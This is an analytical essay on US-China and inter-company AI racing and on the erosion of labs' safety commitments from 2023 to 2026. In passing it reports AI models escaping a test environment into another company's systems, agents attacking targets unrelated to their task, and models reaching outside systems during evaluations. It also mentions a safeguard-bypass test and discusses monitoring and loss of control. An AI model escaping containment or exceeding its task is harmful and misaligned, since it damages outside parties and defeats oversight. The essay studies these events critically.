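A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if nobody in Beijing has ordered a rush to build AGI. According to Anthropic, the Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and hack foreign governments, and in Xinjiang its security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and some of those people refuse orders. AI could do the work instead. Aschenbrenner feared that an obedient robotic army and police would end the risk of coups and revolts, which could make a dictatorship permanent.

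The military danger doesn't depend on AGI either. China's army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the weaknesses. This is the best argument for taking a lead of a few months seriously, because it relies on a capability that already exists.

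Chinese companies also appear to be less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. It points out that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI. Amodei replies that China has behaved aggressively abroad and would be less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. Aschenbrenner points to China's declared aim of taking Taiwan. That aim is good evidence of a danger to Taiwan but much weaker evidence of a plan to dominate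 the world, and Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the party's intentions.

A race-to-build rationale for an American sprint to AGI depends heavily on the belief that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI. The evidence does not yet support that belief, though it does support the view that China is a capable competitor with a repressive government.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival. They then ask what such governments would do.

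A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep pace or interfere before the leader got too far ahead. The leader would also have to overcome its opponents' nuclear weapons. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to strike first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited attack on data centres.

The leader could avoid this danger in only three cases. The opponent might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or the opponent might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because an opponent that can't steal the leader's work has more reason to attack.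 If its spies can steal the work, the lead disappears.

If the leading country avoided war, it could still lose control of its own AI system. The sudden jump in capability that made its advantage decisive would leave little time to check whether its methods of control still worked. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could probably defeat the country's own army too. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would be powerful enough to overthrow their own government.

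Amodei acknowledges this last danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that democracies may use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Katzke and Futerman would reply that a country developing superintelligence quickly and in secret has little chance to enforce such a rule.

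Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over data centres, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief would make an attack less likely, but it would also leave those officials no reason to race. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving very rapidly.

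Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a game. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which neither country wants to race but each will if it expects the other to. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, because a lone racer still risks war, loss of control and a coup. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the other side races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be better either way.

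Given these payoffs, the United States does better by holding back if the chance that China also holds back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. If that chance is p, holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

This conclusion depends on the low value assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back before doing the same. At 12, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner believes that a careful American victory would preserve freedom, so he is unlikely to value it at only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. The disagreement is about whether the winner could control what it had built and whether its own democracy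 would survive.

Even people who accept the danger can find racing rational. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. The leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, so they build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%.

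Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it quickly and win. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so inspectors could check for it without learning military secrets. This is the weakest part of their case, because American companies train their most advanced models in commercial data centres and sell them to the public, and a superintelligence project could look very similar until late in its development. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to detect.

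### Further arguments against racing

Supporters of racing answer Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage by arguing that AI could improve itself so quickly that a few months' lead would become enormous. But such rapid improvement would also make it more likely that nobody would control the resulting AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the value of racing in two steps, first because a race is dangerous and then because winning may not be decisive. In the revised game, a player gets 3 from either racing alone or mutual restraint, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better whenever there is any chance the opponent will race.

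Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also needs restraint to make the opponent less likely to race and cooperation to have benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, for example, a country should hold back when it was more than 50% sure that its opponent would too. They take no position on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race whatever happens, a situation they consider unrealistic.

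They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous ability achieves little if competition prevents the company from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. The best reply is Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety researchers need advanced models, which they can now also use as assistants. But slower development would delay the danger along with the research, and give researchers longer with each model.

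In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another option, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that as data centres become better protected against hackers, the only credible threat left might be a missile strike.

Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could provoke China into starting one. Aschenbrenner expected China to notice anyway, once AI was earning huge revenues and companies were building enormous data centres. The reaction to Mythos Preview gives him some support. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The analyst was alarmed by what an American model could do, and more careful language in Washington would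 not have changed that.

One of their proposals, sharing safety methods, would help even if China is already racing. No country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help only if the danger came from a rival's carelessness rather than an intent to do harm.

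Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, makes the more basic objection on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people may be racing even though the situation doesn't reward them for it. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Competition from other cities doesn't make it wise to bring in the biggest horse.

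But a city that refuses its horse may not be safe. If another city's horse contains treasure, that city may become powerful enough to conquer its neighbours, and if the horse contains soldiers, they may move on to other cities. Grace's comparison shows why a rival's haste is not enough to justify one's own, but not that refusing alone is safe. That is why she objects to people who treat their competitors as committed to the race and give up on coordination.

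### American companies race one another

In February 2025 Amodei answered the charge that he was encouraging a race by telling ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were equal, nothing would stop either of them from going faster. Anthropic repeated the argument in 2026, saying that a close contest would push companies to release models without prudent safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. Aschenbrenner likewise wanted the United States to have a lead of two years instead of two months, so that it could spend six months of that lead on safety at a critical moment. The race model by Armstrong and his colleagues supports this reasoning, because in that model a leader that knows how far along its rivals are can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

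Export controls suit this aim better than a sprint because they widen the lead by slowing the follower, without requiring American companies to hurry. But a lead reduces the danger only if someone uses it to be careful, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

The companies can't easily use the national lead either. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies were near the frontier in the United States and one in China. If one American company paused for six months, it might still be ahead of China, but it would probably fall behind its American competitors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities when it came out on 9 November 2026. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A national lead of 12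 to 24 months would give neither company time to pause unless a law or an agreement held back both.

General Groves ran the only American bomb project, so when the German threat disappeared, he had no domestic competitor to race. If China abandoned AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another. The Alsos mission had to investigate whether Germany was building a bomb, but these companies' rivalry is public because they sell their models openly and compete for the same staff and investors. To justify this race, each company would have to show that an American competitor's success would be worse than its own, and the argument about authoritarian governments doesn't help them do that.

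## Safety commitments under competition, 2023–2026

While competing with one another, the American developers also made safety commitments. In July 2023 several of them, including OpenAI and Google, made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and disclosure. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies listed dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they would then need. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. Because each company chose its own safeguards, outsiders can judge its later conduct against them.

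### Months of testing, then days

OpenAI's first big chance to apply its framework came with GPT-4o in May 2024. According to the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites three people who said the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI had sent launch party invitations before testing began.

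Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch of GPT-4o had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the safety tests said that staff had completed all of them, but that rushing was "just not the best way to do it". Shortening the tests was still cutting corners, because some testers thought they needed longer. It was a mild case, since the employees who complained expected the model to pass.

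The insiders blamed a deadline. Competition with Google may have influenced the date, since GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, but companies in any industry like to upstage a competitor.

A year later, testers had even less time. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, they could spend up to six months testing it, and Windows Central reports that they found dangerous capabilities two months in. In April 2025, eight people, some OpenAI employees and the rest outside testers, told the *Financial Times* that they now had "just days" (TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises their account). Some had less than a week for o3, OpenAI's next model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said it had "relatively little time" with o3 (TechTwisted, *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*).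 METR's statement is better evidence than the anonymous complaints because METR put its name to it and needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access to models.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. This answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for those in which experts retrain a model on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this kind of retraining only on older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested unfinished versions of some models, which a former employee called bad practice. The company said those versions were nearly identical to the ones it released.

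OpenAI named no rival in its reply, but people familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures". In the passage Goldbach (2025) reproduces, the *Financial Times* described OpenAI as racing Meta, Google and xAI "to cash in on the cutting-edge technology". One tester said "they want it out faster" because there was more demand for the model. These explanations are about rivals and money rather than fear of what Google or Meta might do with AGI.

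### Missing safety reports

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report for it. According to Fortune (2025), Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. PauseAI, a campaign group, records that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing report by saying the model was an "experimental" release.

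Google published a six-page safety document in mid-April, which at least one specialist in AI governance called "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would accompany the model's final version. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. TIME quotes a statement accompanying their letter that warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards". Google replied that the model had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including tests by the British government's AI Security Institute.

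The evidence shows a failure to disclose, but Google may well have tested the model thoroughly. Still, calling the model "experimental" is a poor reason for withholding the report, because the public could use the model regardless of the label. In giving this reason, Google did not mention a rival, deadline or cost.

Musk's company xAI signed the same summit commitments as Google in May 2024. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, then published one in August. Musk has expressed sympathy with longtermism, so xAI isn't a clear example of a developer without longtermist roots.

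Meta's February 2025 framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave no more help than a competitor's existing one would not cross them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and most leading Chinese companies had published no safety test results by 2025. Haste and secrecy were therefore common among companies with little or no connection to longtermist founders or funding.

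### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, a few days after the reports about testing times. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The clause explicitly makes a rival's conduct a possible reason to weaken a safeguard. Fortune reported criticism of the clause and of a separate decision to stop requiring tests for persuasion risks under the framework. OpenAI said it made that decision because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

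Under the full framework, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that the rival had acted and then judging that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

The reasoning is sound for one company acting alone. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from an unguarded model, blocking the same help in another model prevents little. But several companies could use this argument in turn, each finding that its own change added almost nothing to the total risk. Glover's bandits reasoned this way when each took a single bean from every plate. If every company has to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

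### Anthropic removes its pledge

Anthropic had promised more than OpenAI. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. But according to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only then, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

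On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described the reason as a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, the policy argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

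Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

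Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since an admission could trigger an expensive safeguard or a pause. They at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is a race-to-build rationale, and it is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic conceded in the same document that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". Before using its own clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival had acted, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation. Anthropic also assumed that others would continue even if it paused. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. Nobody knows how likely that was,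 but the chance was not obviously zero.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower ones:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could speed up AI research dramatically, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while the lead lasts.
- If all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make the same case, Anthropic will delay its own until it is at least as careful as they are.
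- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in which models in the race literature predict the most corner-cutting. The pledge that applies when a company is in the lead would also have had little effect in November 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's newest model within eight days.

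Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the change weakened only future ones. It still lists those future safeguards as what the whole industry would need to keep the risk low, but it no longer promises to adopt them alone. This is corner-cutting, although Anthropic was unusually open about it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced. Glover called this kind of process a spiral, which Anthropic leaves out of its argument by treating competitors' behaviour as fixed.

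### OpenAI reaches its highest risk level

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI coding. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had skipped the protections its framework required for such models, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that the protections were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but it had no definitive test for that ability, and it called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

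A California law had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. OpenAI could have faced millions of dollars in fines for violating its own framework, so it had a strong incentive to blame the wording regardless of what had happened.

In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical, for models that can attack many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several safety experts told Fortune that at least one of the models appeared to have reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but said the definition was vague about how severe the security flaws had to be. When Fortune asked whether the models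 were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a review.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI said it slowed down because its safety standards "must stay ahead" of the risks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified its new model Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

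This is the best evidence that a developer will give up speed in a close race. Read literally, the old promise required OpenAI to stop only until it had specified new safeguards, so the partial pause may have satisfied that promise. The delay did no lasting damage to OpenAI's position, since a later version of Astra was level with the best competing model by November. But the delay lasted two weeks, far less than the pauses Anthropic feared, so it doesn't show that a company could stop for six months and recover.

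In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI had dissolved the team behind the framework in July and described this as streamlining before a possible stock-market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

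OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, OpenAI did not knowingly drop a safeguard to save time. The three common explanations of haste do not cover failures that come from poor judgement.

### Safeguards kept at a cost

OpenAI showed some restraint even with GPT-4o. It released the model in May 2024 but delayed the voice feature for further safety tests, though many users had expected it immediately.

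In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Its tests had not established that its models were dangerous enough to require them, but Anthropic says it acted as a precaution and that the protections came "at reasonable costs". It credits the old policy with forcing it to develop them, and says some other companies later adopted similar ones. This is the effect Amodei expected from a Race to the Top, though Anthropic is assessing its own success.

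Herbst reports that Anthropic decided in October 2026 to remove live internet access from all its internal evaluations, after disclosing that its own models had reached outside systems during tests. The company would restore access only once it had confirmed that its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour.

All these measures took time or money, but none required a company to give up a product permanently. Restraint can also be good publicity. The Decoder notes that OpenAI attracted enormous attention in 2019 by calling its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and two students matched the model's performance a few months later.

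### What departing staff blamed

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024. He said it had become more of a product company and that he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI". Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, said of AI companies that "they’re all in a rush" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

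Saunders and Leike both blamed products, and neither remark suggests that OpenAI's leaders hurried because they feared a worse developer. Jacob Coxon gave that explanation about Anthropic when he left in September 2026, saying that staff there "believe no one else will act responsibly" (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)). The difference may reflect the companies as much as the years, because Anthropic had built its identity on being the careful developer. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, which gave him some reason to think the worst of his former employer, but he made his criticism before the move became public.

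Staff who leave also differ from those who stay, and some may be unable to speak freely. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks. These employees were restricted by contract, whereas security officers had silenced Rotblat in 1944 by threatening to arrest him. Anthropic's 2026 policy rules out agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

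### How far the stated reasons can be trusted

The companies' own explanations differ from those of insiders and reporters.

| Decision | Company's reason | What it names | What insiders or reporters blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests done in a week, 2024 | Denied cutting corners | Nothing | A deadline |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report missing, 2025 | "Experimental" release | Nothing | – |
| o3 tests cut to days, 2025 | Automation, "good balance" | Nothing | Rivals and money |
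| OpenAI's clause on safeguards, 2025 | Others may release unsafe models | A rival | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex protections, 2026 | "Ambiguous" wording, limited autonomy | Nothing | – |
| Anthropic's pledge removed, 2026 | Competitors "blazing ahead", politics, feasibility | Rivals | Competition |
| OpenAI's safety team dissolved, 2026 | Streamlining before a listing | Money | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic named rivals when they changed a general policy. When critics questioned a particular release, OpenAI and Google denied the charge or gave a technical reason. One would expect this if companies choose their reasons partly for how they sound. A company can present a new policy as a response to other people's recklessness, but admitting it skipped a test to beat a rival would confirm the critics' charge. The table therefore probably understates how often rivals and deadlines affected individual releases,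 and it can't show whether executives who named a rival feared that rival or just wanted to outsell it.

No company in the table cited the far future. This is only weak evidence against longtermism as a cause, because the public cares more about competitors than the far future, and a longtermist executive could easily cite competitors instead. Holden Karnofsky, who had run the largest longtermist funder, led the revision of Anthropic's policy. The argument he helped write is about competitors, and someone with no interest in future generations could accept all of it.

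The leaks are selective as well. Eight people complained about OpenAI's testing in 2025, but colleagues who thought a few days was enough had no reason to call a journalist. Reporters also pay more attention to companies that present themselves as careful.

Counting broken promises favors companies that promise little. Anthropic drew press coverage for removing a pledge to pause that many of its competitors had never made. A developer that publishes no safety framework or test results would rank as the most reliable by this count, because it can neglect safety without breaking a public commitment.

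## Developers call for a slower race, September–December 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several companies that had loosened their safety commitments under competitive pressure began to call for a slower race. Some of their staff had already asked for one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of the leading developers asked for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

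### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible, a race-to-build rationale he no longer accepted.

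His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

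Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, but did not say which mattered more. Both are common explanations for haste, and he had little to gain by admitting to commercial pressure.

Hubinger's figure of 10% is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton is supposed to have set for the atomic bomb. But Compton's limit applied to his own project, while Hubinger's figure covers AI from every developer. Someone who thinks most of that risk comes from other companies can still believe that working at Anthropic reduces the total.

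### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models. In a January essay, he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the January essay as a commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

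His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every developer to act as if OpenAI's incident had been its own.

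Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show deception and attacks, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

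His plan has three steps:

- Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because the law may forbid it.
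- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He called this pacing, and said that it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei kept the argument about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Anthropic had estimated in May that the best Chinese models were at least several months behind. If the lead is less than a year, the first two steps cannot safely provide the year or two that Amodei wants. He therefore also asked the US government to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres in other countries.

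Bauschard objects that Amodei expects AI to escape human control when he writes about safety but to obey its government when he writes about China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says in the same passage that Chinese projects will run the same risks of losing control. But he also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that an American company's failure to prevent them prompted his essay.

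### Agreement among rivals

Within an hour or so, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon and Demis Hassabis that evening, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). In his reply, reprinted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

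These men's distrust of one another had contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mok thought their replies seemed almost coordinated, and pointed out that they all had financial and political interests in the question as well as fears about safety.

Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies saw their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. He also noted pressure from the stock market, where AI shares fell that week.

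Other critics doubted that the companies would slow down at all. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf argued that such supervisors are effective only because governments can punish banks. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Going public adds owners who may object when the company slows down, though it doesn't itself speed up research.

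Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would buy time without giving up "commercial advantage". If every company slows equally, the leader stays in front. A leader would want such an agreement whether it feared a catastrophe or mainly wanted to protect its lead, so the essay is poor evidence of Amodei's motive. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing is only slightly better evidence of his, because Nolan had reported days earlier that the timetable was already slipping towards 2027.

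Development continued meanwhile. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI started training a model much more powerful than Astra. On 28 September, rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that companies had released stronger models since agreeing to pace themselves. Those models must have been nearly finished when Amodei's essay appeared, so their release is weak evidence that the companies were not slowing down. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record eight weeks after the essay, is stronger evidence, although Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast".

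### Whether companies may agree to slow down

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected more simply that if the companies really feared what they were building, they could just agree not to build it.

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

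The law gives companies a real reason to avoid the agreement Sacks had in mind. But it does not stop any of them from slowing down alone, so it explains only why they asked for the government's help.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic was slower to seek legislation for the rest of the essay's proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said in October that its draft bill did not include everything the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people treat a bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. By that measure, Anthropic was not yet asking Congress for a slowdown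 a month after calling one necessary.

### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry treated the essay, a chief executive's blog post, as if it were American policy. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

The state newspaper *Global Times* quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation but wanted to widen the American lead by restricting China's chips and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe AI will decide national security.

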